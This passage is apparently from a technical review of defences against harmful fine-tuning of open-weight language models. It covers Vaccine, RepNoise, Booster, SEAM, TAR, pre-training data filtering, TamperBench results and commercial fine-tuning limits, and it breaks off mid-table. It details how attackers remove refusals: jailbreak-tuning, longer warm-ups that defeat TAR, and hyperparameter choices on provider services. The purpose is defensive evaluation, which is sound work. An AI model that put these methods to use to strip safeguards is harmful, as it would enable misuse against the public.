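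Nearly all of these defences are extra training with a special loss. Let θ be the model's weights. The safety loss L_s(θ) is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and the capability loss L_c(θ) is low when it does well on ordinary tasks. The harmful loss L_h(θ) is low when the model finds harmful answers probable, so this is the loss an attacker tries to reduce. The starting point for every defence is

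L_align(θ) = L_s(θ) + L_c(θ)

The survey finds four templates for what to build on top of it. In one, the model learns to stay safe while something disturbs it:

maximum over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ), plus λ × L_c(θ)

Here δ is a disturbance, Δ is the set of disturbances the defender considers, and λ is the weight of the extra capability term. Vaccine, a defence from 2024, disturbs the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as the model processes a prompt. Harmful fine-tuning shifts the activations, so training a model to refuse under such shifts should make it harder to corrupt, although the training covers only shifts up to a chosen size.

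RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to remove the information an attacker would build on. Its template is

L_align(θ) − β × L_h(θ) + α × R(θ)

The minus sign rewards the model for assigning low probability to harmful answers. R measures how much usable structure remains in the activations for harmful text, and RepNoise reduces R by pushing those activations towards random noise.

A look-ahead defence simulates an attack during safety training and adds a penalty R that depends on the outcome:

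L_align(θ) + λ × R(θ′), where θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack

*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) simulates a single step of harmful training, which changes the weights from θ to θ′. It then penalises the amount by which that step lowers the harmful loss, L_h(θ) − L_h(θ′), multiplied by a weight λ. If the harmful loss falls from 3.0 to 2.4 and λ is 5, the penalty adds 3.0 to the total loss. Safety training therefore favours weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat, so an attacker's first steps achieve little. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for fine-tuning services, not to defend against attackers who have the weights.

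The same template can also make a model break down under harmful training. A defence called CTRAP simulates one step of that training and then trains the resulting model to give a fixed error output in ordinary conversations.

The last template directly couples harmful learning to a loss of capability:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this with gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Write g_h for the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c for the gradient of the capability loss. SEAM's coupling term is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An attacker's step with learning rate η changes the weights by −η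 × g_h. To a first approximation, the capability loss then changes by

−η × |g_h| × |g_c| × cos(g_h, g_c)

where |g| is the length of a gradient. If the cosine is negative, this change is positive, so a step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at ordinary tasks.

SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker needs more steps and does more damage along the way. Unlike the template, SEAM has no separate loss for ordinary tasks, because Wang and colleagues found that training on refusals preserved usefulness better. They report that light attacks on a SEAM model produced little harmfulness and that heavy ones made it collapse. But the approximation holds only near the released weights, since both gradients change as the weights move.

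Zloczower and colleagues see the same weakness in all four templates. Each protects the model against a limited version of an attack, such as a disturbance of bounded size or a few simulated steps, and nothing maintains that protection once the attacker is training. This is a good reason to doubt these defences, but it does not prove that they must fail as soon as an attack exceeds what the developer simulated.

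### TAR's simulated attacks

The most elaborate look-ahead defence is TAR, short for tampering attack resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, mainly used it to keep a model from giving out knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They began by scrambling the model's activations for text on the chosen subject, much as RepNoise does. The main training then repeated this loop 750 times:

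1. Take the current weights and fine-tune them for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At intervals along the simulated attack, measure how far the attacked model is from the desired behaviour, and compute the change in weights that would correct it.
3. Average these corrections and combine them with one that preserves performance on harmless text.
4. Go back to the weights from before the attack, apply the combined correction to them, and start again.

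The loop searches for weights that minimise

λ_TR × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

where the average is over the simulated attacks, L_TR is the loss after an attack, and L_retain is the loss on harmless text. In the biology version, λ_TR was 4 and λ_retain was 1. Calculating the correction exactly would mean tracing how a small change in the starting weights affects all 64 steps, which is too expensive for a model with billions of weights. TAR instead treats the shift caused by the attack as fixed. If an attack moves one weight from 0.50 to 0.47 and the correction calculated at 0.47 is an increase of 0.01, the loop raises the original weight to 0.51.

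The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for a high harmful loss after the attack, it learned to make the loss spike in the attacker's first few steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding high entropy worked better, keeping the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next words, so a model with maximum entropy is guessing at random.

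The protection also lasted longer than the simulated attacks used to train it. In one test, the attacker's loss stayed high for 1,000 steps, although the simulated attacks had only 64. When the team varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps, the longer ones gave longer protection but required more computing.

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on which guessing scores 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% on the biology questions before any defence, and an average of 35.2% after TAR and a range of fine-tuning attacks. But TAR alone, before any attack, also lowered accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After five attacks, the average ASR on disguised harmful requests was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the same model with its ordinary refusal training.

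### Six defences under continued training

Zloczower and colleagues built six defences into each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vaccine, Booster, CTRAP, VAA, SAM-unlearning and SDD. VAA is similar to Vaccine but disturbs the weights and focuses on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. SAM-unlearning trains the model to forget harmful answers while disturbing its weights. SDD teaches the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, so that an attacker who trains those answers away also damages the model's ability to follow instructions. The experiment did not include TAR, SEAM or any defence that removes information from the activations, such as RepNoise.

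The attack used LoRA to fine-tune models on 9,000 harmful questions with harmful answers from the public dataset BeaverTails. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps at a batch size of 8. The team used peak learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.0001, for a total of 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended ones. They saved 21 checkpoints per run and gave each a StrongREJECT score, averaged over 1,000 new harmful prompts. They also measured capability as average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, with 600 questions in all.

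Harmfulness was higher at the end of training than at release in all 72 defended runs, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences made practically no difference by the end. The six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. The defences also usually did little to delay the increase. In most defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model.

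The figure of 72 out of 72 sounds more uniform than the results were, since the smallest rise was 0.022 and the largest 0.520. These four runs at the highest learning rate show the variety:

| Model and defence | Harmfulness | Capability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Vaccine | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| Zephyr-7B, CTRAP | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| Qwen3-8B, VAA | peak of 0.363, end at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
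| Zephyr-7B, VAA | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, making the model both more harmful and more capable. Attacking the model defended with CTRAP reduced its capability by 13%, which would slightly exceed the 10% limit that *TamperBench* sets, though the fall was measured on a different test. The attack on Qwen3 with VAA left a model of little use, which scored about as well as random guessing on four-choice questions.

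VAA on Zephyr is the exception, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defence cut Zephyr's measured capability from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack, a loss of more than a third.

Each run used one random seed, and all used the same dataset and loss. This hardly matters where a defence failed, but it matters for VAA on Zephyr, where another seed, other data or a fourth epoch might have given a different result. The attack data also contained no ordinary examples. An attacker who mixed some in might preserve more of the model's capability, so the self-destruction seen here may be easier to avoid than it appears from these runs.

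The team also tested some defences outside the conditions they were designed for. Booster and several others came from research on fine-tuning services, and the team had to adapt SAM-unlearning, originally a method for removing biological knowledge, to harmful requests in general. They chose the settings of four defences partly by performance on the same 600 questions later used to measure capability. The results therefore apply to these particular versions. Better-tuned ones might last longer, but given the similar outcomes on Llama-3.1, tuning alone would probably not solve the problem.

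### The earlier re-evaluation of RepNoise and TAR

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already found weaknesses in RepNoise and TAR without lengthening the attacks. For *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, they downloaded the two teams' published protected models and repeated the original attacks with small changes.

The RepNoise team reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their software always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran the attack with five different seeds at each of three learning rates. At two of those rates, the most harmful of the five models was almost as harmful as an unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack. The attack succeeded more consistently when they switched to a widely used training program.

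Three attacks on TAR that had originally failed or only partly succeeded were repeated with five seeds each. The best run of every attack brought accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60%, close to the level before TAR. This counts as a failure of the defence against an attacker who holds the weights, because they can run an attack five times and keep the best result. A developer that trains a model once, with no wish to harm it, gets the result of a single seed.

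Changing the learning-rate schedule made the attack on TAR even more reliable. Training often begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually from zero. One of the original attacks used a 30-step warm-up followed by a constant rate. Qi and colleagues used a 100-step warm-up and then let the rate decline, and the attack consistently recovered most of the lost accuracy. They found that gradients in a TAR model are extremely large at the start of fine-tuning, so the first updates destabilise training unless a longer warm-up keeps them small. Much of TAR's resistance therefore seems to have come from this early instability, which an attacker can prevent with a standard setting.

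Training the TAR model only on text that its designers had marked as harmless, with the longer warm-up, also recovered much of its score on the WMDP biology questions. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back many harmful answers. Harmless text can't teach a model dangerous facts it lacks, so Qi and colleagues concluded that neither defence had removed the information.

They also found side effects. The TAR model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, because it often produced nonsense. Although TAR was meant to protect against one kind of misuse, it caused safety erosion, raising the share of harmful instructions the model fulfilled in a general test from 4.3% to 18.8%.

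Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed part of this in a later version of their paper. Their data-loading software had ignored the seeds they set, so the test attacks presented examples only in orders already used in TAR's training. After they fixed this, resistance was consistent for 500 steps and variable between 500 and 1,000. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, instead of the original claim of up to 5,000.

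*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that a person with the weights can get harmful answers from models protected by TAR and SEAM without any further training.

### Removing the knowledge before the model learns it

All of these defences start with a model that already has harmful capabilities. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text on dangerous biology from the pre-training data so that their models would never learn it.

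The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious terms. The strict filter discarded all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main pre-training documents. A milder filter differed only in the final stage of pre-training, where it kept flagged documents that a small language model classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without the filters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and showed no visible loss of general ability.

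O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text for 10,000 steps, about three times as many as in the attack on the six defences. They did this both with LoRA and by training all the weights. The models resisted substantially throughout, whereas earlier defences had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Equally long training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the filtered-out knowledge. Circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's activations for harmful text, quickly stopped working under the same harmless training.

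Filtering probably lasts longer because the attacker has to teach the model something new rather than uncover what it already knows. More training steps don't help much with that unless the attacker also has good data, which may be harder to get than computing time. O'Brien and colleagues point out that their longest attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, while WMDP's test questions and training texts cost over $200,000 to make.

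The protection fails when someone supplies the filtered knowledge again. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented it from using the supplied text to answer well, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

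The result also doesn't show that filtering can protect refusals, because the models had no chat training and so no refusals to lose. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic and generally harmful text sometimes made their models easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but much less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with anything. If so, filtering can limit what a compliant model knows, but the developer still needs another way to keep the model from becoming compliant.

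### Training length in a developer's pipeline

An outsider who can only supply data cannot control how long training lasts, and harmful examples make up a much smaller share of the data. Zloczower and colleagues trained the model on 27,000 harmful examples over three epochs, counting repeats. If an outsider supplied 1% of a developer's training data, the model would have to process 2.7 million examples to see as many harmful ones. The other 99% would train it for different purposes, and the developer would probably use larger batches, so the harmful examples would affect the weights differently. The 72 runs therefore give no estimate of what such an outsider could achieve.

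Defences built into released weights wear off because nothing maintains them after release. A developer that runs the training can maintain them by including safety examples in every update, repeating the defence training, or using methods that work only while it controls the fine-tuning. A defence that lasts 500 steps is of little use against someone who has the weights, but it might be enough for a developer that renews it every 200 steps.

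But a continual learner, a model that its developer keeps training after release, will eventually exceed any number of training steps that a defence has survived. Most of its data will be ordinary, and none of the 72 runs used ordinary data. The experiments that did use it give mixed results. RepNoise failed after training on 100 harmless examples, but Qi and colleagues used sets known to be damaging: identity-shifting examples like those from 2023, and examples that earlier researchers had picked for their effect on safety. A developer's typical data might do less harm.

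The results for TAR differ even more. Tamirisa and colleagues trained a TAR-protected model on economics texts for two epochs. Its knowledge of economics improved, while its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. Qi and colleagues undid much of the protection with harmless text, but they used a learning rate of 0.00002, ten times the rate Tamirisa and colleagues used. The texts and schedules also differed, so the learning rate may not fully explain the difference in results. Developers would at least have to test a defence at the learning rate they use, and keep testing as updates accumulate.

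Self-destruction is a poor fit for this setting because it could let an outsider's harmful examples damage the model that everyone uses. This damage might even happen by accident. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that honest users of a TAR model must keep the restricted subject out of their training data, or the model may perform badly. A release gate that tests general ability should catch a large drop in performance, but the developer would then have to discard the update.

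SEAM's formula is symmetrical, so if the two gradients point in opposite directions, a step that improves ordinary performance also makes harmful answers less probable. Ordinary updates would then strengthen the protection, at least at first. But the gradients change during training, and it is an open question whether they would stay opposed over months of updates.

Filtering seems to suit a continual learner best, since its effect survived long training on harmless text. But new training data can contain facts that the developer removed before, so the developer would have to filter every update as carefully as the original pre-training data. Supplying a filtered model with text can restore the missing knowledge, and a developer that hosts the model can make use of this weakness. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users, such as biologists with a legitimate need, a version of the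 model that can consult a database of restricted material, while everyone else gets the model without the database.

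## TamperBench under strong and weakened attacks

Experiments with different attackers usually also differ in model, defence and grader, so it is hard to tell how much the attacker's control affects the results. TamperBench comes closest to testing this directly. Hossain and colleagues built it to measure how well open-weight models keep refusing harmful requests after tampering. They also attacked defended models twice, once with the usual freedom and once with tight limits on data and training steps. On one model, one defence nearly eliminated the harm from the limited attack but gave little or no protection against the full attack.

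### The search for the worst case

The main comparison covers 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, mostly from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They include chat models and base models, which have had only pre-training. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a built-in defence, and for these the team used weights published by the defences' designers. Further runs used models with 32 and 70 billion weights, which are smaller than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

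The benchmark applies nine kinds of tampering:

| Category | Kinds of tampering |
|---|---|
| Harmless data | Full fine-tuning; LoRA |
| Openly harmful data | Full fine-tuning; LoRA; multilingual fine-tuning |
| Covert harmful data (jailbreak-tuning) | Backdoor; competing objectives; style modulation |
| No change to the weights | Embedding attack, which alters the model's internal representation of a prompt |

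TamperBench ran 40 trials for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. In each trial, a search program called Optuna picked a learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.001, a batch size, a training length and a few other settings. TamperBench then trained the model with those settings and measured its StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Optuna uses the results of earlier trials to pick settings that are likely to do more harm, so it finds harmful settings faster than random guessing would.

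After the search, the team applied the benchmark's 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy and reported the most harmful of the remaining runs. The reported harm is a lower bound on what someone with the weights could achieve. The search optimized only for harm, so many of its 40 trials may have used settings that damaged the model beyond the accuracy limit. The datasets were also small, and in a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best scores from about 0.63 to about 0.7. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that researchers have barely tested tamper-resistant models against other changes, such as pruning a model or merging it with another. Researchers also don't know in general which attack settings a thorough test needs.

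The capability limit is also less exact than it looks, because accuracy is measured on only 140 questions. A model that gets 44% of them right can lose about six correct answers before the run no longer counts, and the standard error of its score is also about six answers. Using the same questions before and after the attack removes some of this noise, but runs close to the limit could easily have ended up on the wrong side of it.

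### An attacker's worst case and a developer's

Taking the maximum makes sense for an attacker who has the weights and can keep the best of 40 runs. Such a search also takes little compute. The embedding attack takes about three hours per model on one A100, a common data-centre processor, and Hossain and colleagues say a 40-trial search for a fine-tuning attack needs about the same amount of compute. Casper and colleagues estimate even an attack of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

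A developer training a model for its own users chooses settings to make it useful and, unlike an attacker, has good reason to discard a run that turns out harmful. Suppose that 5% of the settings in the search range would remove a model's refusals and leave it useful. Forty random trials would have an 87% chance (1 − 0.95^40) of finding at least one of them, and a guided search should do better. A single run with randomly chosen settings would have a 5% chance, and developers choose more carefully than that. If the share were 60% for another model, TamperBench would probably give the two models similar scores, although the second would be far riskier for a developer to keep training.

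A developer judging its own risk would need to know how harmful the model becomes at the settings that work best for the task, and how much the result varies between runs. The 40 trials contain some of this information, but taking the maximum discards it. *TamperTest*, another benchmark for open-weight models, keeps more of it by tracking safety and capability throughout fine-tuning and summarizing the whole course in one number, the tamper resistance integral. This would help show whether a model loses its refusals early or late in training, although the training it tracks is still adversarial.

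A developer needs a worst-case estimate before it publishes a model's weights, since it can't take them back. Wallace and colleagues made one for gpt-oss by maliciously fine-tuning it. The fine-tuned version scored lower than OpenAI's closed model o3 on tests of dangerous biology and hacking skills. OpenAI had already rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both areas. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

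### Results for the 21 models

Every model had a worst-case StrongREJECT score above 0.74 within the capability limit. This held across model sizes and families, and none of the five defences prevented it. However, the score measures how harmful a model is after the attack, and some models were not very safe to begin with. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before any tampering and 0.89 after the worst attack.

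In an earlier version of the paper, the worst cases all exceeded 0.68. That version also gives averages over the malicious attacks, using each attack's most harmful setting within the limit.

| Model | Worst case | Average over malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Triplet | 0.87 | 0.52 |

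Triplet, a defence that builds on circuit breaking, lowered the average by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01. It therefore offers almost no protection against an attacker who can try every method and keep the best, though it may be quite useful against one who knows only one method or whose access permits only some. The embedding attack, for example, requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a fine-tuning service don't have.

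The jailbreak-tuning attacks were usually the most harmful, even though only 2% of their training data was harmful. Researchers developed them to get past the screening of fine-tuning services, but TamperBench runs them with settings that the attacker chooses freely. In the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the senior researchers, says the weaknesses may not be unique to open models. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo makes that plausible, but TamperBench tested no closed models, and its scores don't measure how much harm the same data would do under a provider's settings and checks.

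Harmless data did less damage. The average over the two harmless methods was 0.34 for Qwen3-8B and between 0.41 and 0.62 for the Llama-3-8B models. Hossain and colleagues present these runs as accidental misuse. The training data fit that description, but the settings don't, because the researchers again searched for those that did the most harm, allowing up to 19 epochs of training on 128 passages from books. Someone adapting a model for real work would choose settings by how well the model did that work, which plain book text can't measure. The scores therefore better estimate how bad an accident could be than how bad one usually is. They don't contradict the earlier experiments in which careful tuning prevented much of the erosion.

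TAR, the defence that trains against simulated attacks, gave little protection and greatly reduced capability. When the team built TAR into Llama-3-8B-Instruct themselves and repeated five attacks from the original paper, the average harm score was 0.717, compared with 0.760 without the defence. The published TAR model scored only 16% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored 44%. Most of the questions have ten answer options, so guessing would give about 10%. Part of the loss was due to format, since 22% of the TAR model's responses didn't contain an answer letter. But the model still scored only 24% with a more lenient grader that accepted answers written out in words. The capability limit doesn't count this loss, because it compares each attacked model with the same model just before the attack.

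Harm scores also depend on how well a model writes. Qwen3-0.6B-Base had a lower malicious average than the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family (0.69 against 0.83), but it refused about as rarely (15% of requests against 12%). It scored lower mostly because its answers were less specific and less convincing. A low score for a small model is therefore weak evidence that its refusals are durable.

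The scores also depend on the grader. Those above come from GPT-4o-mini following the StrongREJECT rules. When a smaller model trained to reproduce such scores did the grading, Qwen3-8B's malicious average was 0.57 instead of 0.74, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct's stayed at 0.77. Comparisons between model families are therefore much less certain than the finding that every model had a serious weakness.

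### The same defences against a limited attacker

For the second experiment, Hossain and colleagues weakened the attack by limiting the attacker to at most 64 training steps and making only 2% of the data harmful. They also retuned the defences for this attack, using a search of 30 trials to find the settings that gave the model the lowest harm score after an attack. The attacker had a separate search for the training settings that did the most harm.

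The defences included Booster, which makes an attacker's first training steps less effective, and a simplified form of TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. The StrongREJECT scores for Booster show how much the attacker's control matters:

| Attack and defence | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened attack, no defence | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Weakened attack, Booster | 0.07 | 0.41 |
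| Strong attack, Booster | 0.82 or higher | 0.82 or higher |
| Verdict for a limited attacker | Very effective | Some help |
| Verdict for a weight holder | Fails | Fails |

No other configuration did better against the strong attack; all scored at least 0.82. Booster's effectiveness depended on the attacker: it almost solved the problem for the weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, removing 88% of the harm, but was useless against the strong attack.

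Poor reimplementation probably doesn't explain the defences' failures. The team tested some of its versions under the original papers' milder conditions and found that they worked. T-Vaccine, a variant of Vaccine that concentrates on the layers most relevant to safety, kept Llama-2-7B's rate of harmful answers at 7% when 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Its designers had reported about 15%. SDD, which teaches a model to give irrelevant answers to harmful prompts, protected against fine-tuning on a set of ten examples. Many of the contradictory claims about such defences may arise because designers and critics correctly report the results of attacks of different strength. Casper and colleagues write that, across the field, designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, whereas outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred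 steps.

Much of the reduction in harm came from limiting the attacker. Without a defence, the weakened attack reached 0.56 on both models, compared with worst cases of 0.87 for Qwen3-8B and 0.82 for Llama-3-8B-Base in the earlier version of the paper. On the Llama model, restricting the attacker lowered the harm by about 0.26, and adding Booster lowered it by another 0.15. A provider that can restrict training may gain more from doing so than from building in a defence, at least for some models.

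The experiment changed the attack's length, its data and the tuning of the defences together, so it can't separate their effects. The limit on steps probably mattered more than the small share of harmful data. The jailbreak-tuning attacks in the main comparison also had only 2% harmful data, and they were usually the strongest. The openly harmful attacks there could run for up to 512 steps, while the weakened attack stopped at 64. If it used batches of 8 to 64 examples, as the main search did for LoRA, those 64 steps would cover between 512 and 4,096 examples, of which roughly 10 to 80 would be harmful. Booster is meant to slow down these first steps, so it could plausibly hold for 64 of them and fail later.

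It also doesn't explain why Booster worked so much better on Qwen3-8B. One possibility is that Qwen3-8B had already learned to refuse during post-training, while Llama-3-8B-Base had only been pre-trained and had to learn to refuse at the same time as it learned the defence. This is a guess, since there are only two models to compare. The retuning may also make Booster look somewhat better than it is, because the defences' settings were chosen for the attack they then faced. A real developer has to choose a defence before knowing what the attacker will do.

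### The weakened attack and restricted access

The weakened attacker resembles a fine-tuning customer in some ways. A customer who expects the provider to screen the data might well keep the harmful share to 2%. But customers can raise that share if the screening proves weak, and they can train for far longer than 64 steps. They may therefore be able to do more harm than the experiment suggests.

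The customer has less freedom in other respects. The benchmark's search could try any learning rate in its range and vary the template that marks where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. A provider normally fixes the template and limits the learning rate. It also charges for every job and might notice dozens of jobs with nearly identical data. So Booster's score of 0.07 is neither an upper nor a lower bound on what a customer could achieve.

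A provider could make the result apply more directly by adopting the same limits. If it allowed no more than 64 steps and no further training of the finished model, customers could not train for longer than the experiment tested. With a batch size of 64, they could still use about 4,000 examples, which is enough for some ordinary jobs. The provider would also have to keep the share of harmful examples at or below 2%, which is harder because it would have to recognise them. The protection would also depend on the attacker's search having come close to the true worst case.

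The experiment matches the outsider's position less closely in the data-only setting. A 2% share of harmful examples is reasonable to test there, but in a run with a million examples it would mean 20,000 harmful ones, far more than the weakened attack could have used. A developer's run would also be much longer than 64 steps. Both differences could make the outsider more dangerous than the weakened attacker.

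The outsider, however, can't choose the learning rate. The search picked the value that did the most harm, but a developer picks one for its own purposes. The outsider also gets only one attempt and may not learn how it went until the developer releases the model. The average over ordinary runs would therefore describe the outsider's prospects better than the maximum does.

The experiment also left out two of the developer's main precautions, rehearsal and a release gate. Almost any gate that tests refusals would keep a model that scores 0.56 on a standard set of harmful requests from reaching users. A model that scores 0.07 could be a more serious problem if its remaining harmful responses were concentrated on requests that the gate didn't cover.

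To estimate the risk in the data-only setting, an experimenter would have to keep the developer's learning rate and training length and let the attacker choose only a small share of the data. The training would include the developer's usual safety examples, and the experimenter would repeat the run with several random seeds. The useful results would be the share of runs whose models pass the release gate and the harm scores of those models.

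## Commercial fine-tuning services

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service does the training on its own machines. It can inspect the data, change the procedure, test the result and refuse to serve it, much as a developer can when updating its own model. But the customer has far more influence than an outsider who slips examples into a developer's training data, because the customer supplies the whole dataset and usually chooses some of the settings.

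### The customer in research and in practice

Most research on these services uses the threat model (an account of what an attacker wants and can do) from Huang and colleagues' survey. The customer uploads a dataset in which a share p of the examples is harmful and the rest are ordinary. The case where p is 0 covers accidental erosion from harmless data. The provider controls the training method and the hyperparameters, and may filter or alter the data. It also has its own harmful questions for building a defence, some paired with safe answers and some with harmful ones. Its harmful examples must differ from the customer's, since otherwise the provider would already know the attack. A defence succeeds if the tuned model stays harmless and does the customer's task about as well as it would without the defence.

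Real customers have more control than this. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) compared four services as of April 2025. The paper addressed a different security problem, so it recorded the lowest values a customer could set, not the highest.

| Service | Lowest learning-rate setting | Smallest batch | Random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini API | 10^-3 (earlier 10^-45) | 4 (earlier 1) | Fixed |
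| Google, Vertex AI | 10^-45 | Automatic | Fixed |
| OpenAI | 10^-5 (earlier 10^-31) | 1 | Customer chooses |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | 10^-1 | Automatic | Fixed |

The learning-rate figures are not comparable between rows. OpenAI's, for example, is a multiplier on a rate the company has already chosen. The researchers also couldn't recheck the Vertex AI figures in April 2025.

Google introduced the stricter Gemini limits that month, after the team reported its findings. The new limits do little to prevent safety erosion, which tends to get worse at high learning rates and with small batches. A minimum batch size of four may help slightly, but a minimum learning rate only stops honest customers from using the gentlest settings. To limit erosion, a provider would have to cap the learning rate and the number of training steps. Labunets and colleagues doubt that restricting customers' settings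 is workable in general, because datasets of different sizes call for different learning rates.

Developer documentation hosted by Mintlify lists Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for businesses, as the only place to tune Gemini models, so Google's limits may no longer apply to anyone.

### Defences before, during and after fine-tuning

A developer can prepare a model before release so that later training does less damage, as Vaccine, RepNoise and Booster try to do. Such a defence stays in the model when someone downloads it, but its designers have to guess what data the model will later be trained on.

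During fine-tuning, the provider can see the data and change the procedure. It can limit how much the model changes, for instance by freezing the layers that matter most for refusals. Freezing has not worked well on its own, perhaps because training creates other routes through the network to the same harmful answers. A more targeted method penalises changes to the first few words of each answer, which largely determine whether the model refuses or complies. Providers can also mix safety examples into the training data, though Huang and colleagues note that larger customer datasets require more of these examples, which raises the cost. Providers can also tune the model under a neutral system prompt and serve it under one that stresses safety. Screening training examples one at a time has proved insufficient, since even a purpose-built moderation model missed 7.71% of harmful examples and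 wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

The provider can repair the model after fine-tuning. Antidote sets to zero the weights it identifies as most responsible for harmful answers. Safe LoRA uses the difference between the model's weights with and without safety training to work out which directions of change are safe, then projects the customer's update onto them. Repeating the full safety training would be more thorough, but it is expensive to do for every job and may undo the customer's fine-tuning.

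In one defence, the security vector, the provider adds a component that already produces harmful behaviour, so the model has little left to learn from the harmful examples. The provider removes the component when training ends.

Defences that act during or after training work only if a provider controls the training and serves only the finished model. *Gradient Immunity* points out that anyone who tunes released weights can choose another training program and cannot be made to run a repair afterwards.

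### The Bayesian Data Scheduler

A provider can also adapt its defence to the data it receives. In *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025) propose the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which sets the weight of each customer example during training.

Let ℓ_i be the model's current loss on the customer's example i, and let s_i be that example's share of influence. The shares are positive and add up to 1. Leaving aside constants and a term for prior assumptions, the model trains to reduce

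loss on the provider's safety examples + sum over i of s_i × ℓ_i

Behind each share is a raw score w_i, and a higher score gives a larger share. After each training step, the score changes in proportion to

−s_i × (ℓ_i − m), where m is the average loss weighted by the shares

Training gives less weight to examples with above-average loss and more to those with below-average loss. Because the model is also learning safe answers to harmful questions, it continues to assign harmful answers a low probability, so their loss stays high.

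If three examples have equal shares and losses of 0.5, 0.7 and 2.4, the average loss is 1.2. The scores then change in proportion to +0.23, +0.17 and −0.40, and the third example's share starts to shrink toward zero. The comparison with the average is necessary because, in versions where each score depended only on its own example's loss, every score fell and the model learned little from the harmless data either.

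The method is Bayesian because it treats the shares and the model's weights as unknowns and looks for values that are probable given both datasets. In practice, this adds a little random noise to each update.

Hu and colleagues tested BDS on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 safety examples and 1,000 customer examples, most of them from a sentiment-classification task. They trained with LoRA for 20 epochs (2,000 steps), using a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 10. For 1,000 harmful test prompts, the table gives the percentage of responses that a moderation model judged unsafe. The last column gives accuracy on the customer's task, averaged over the five mixes. Lisa, one of the methods compared, alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data.

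| Method | 0% harmful | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 1.3 | 21.9 | 33.7 | 49.3 | 61.7 | 90.4% |
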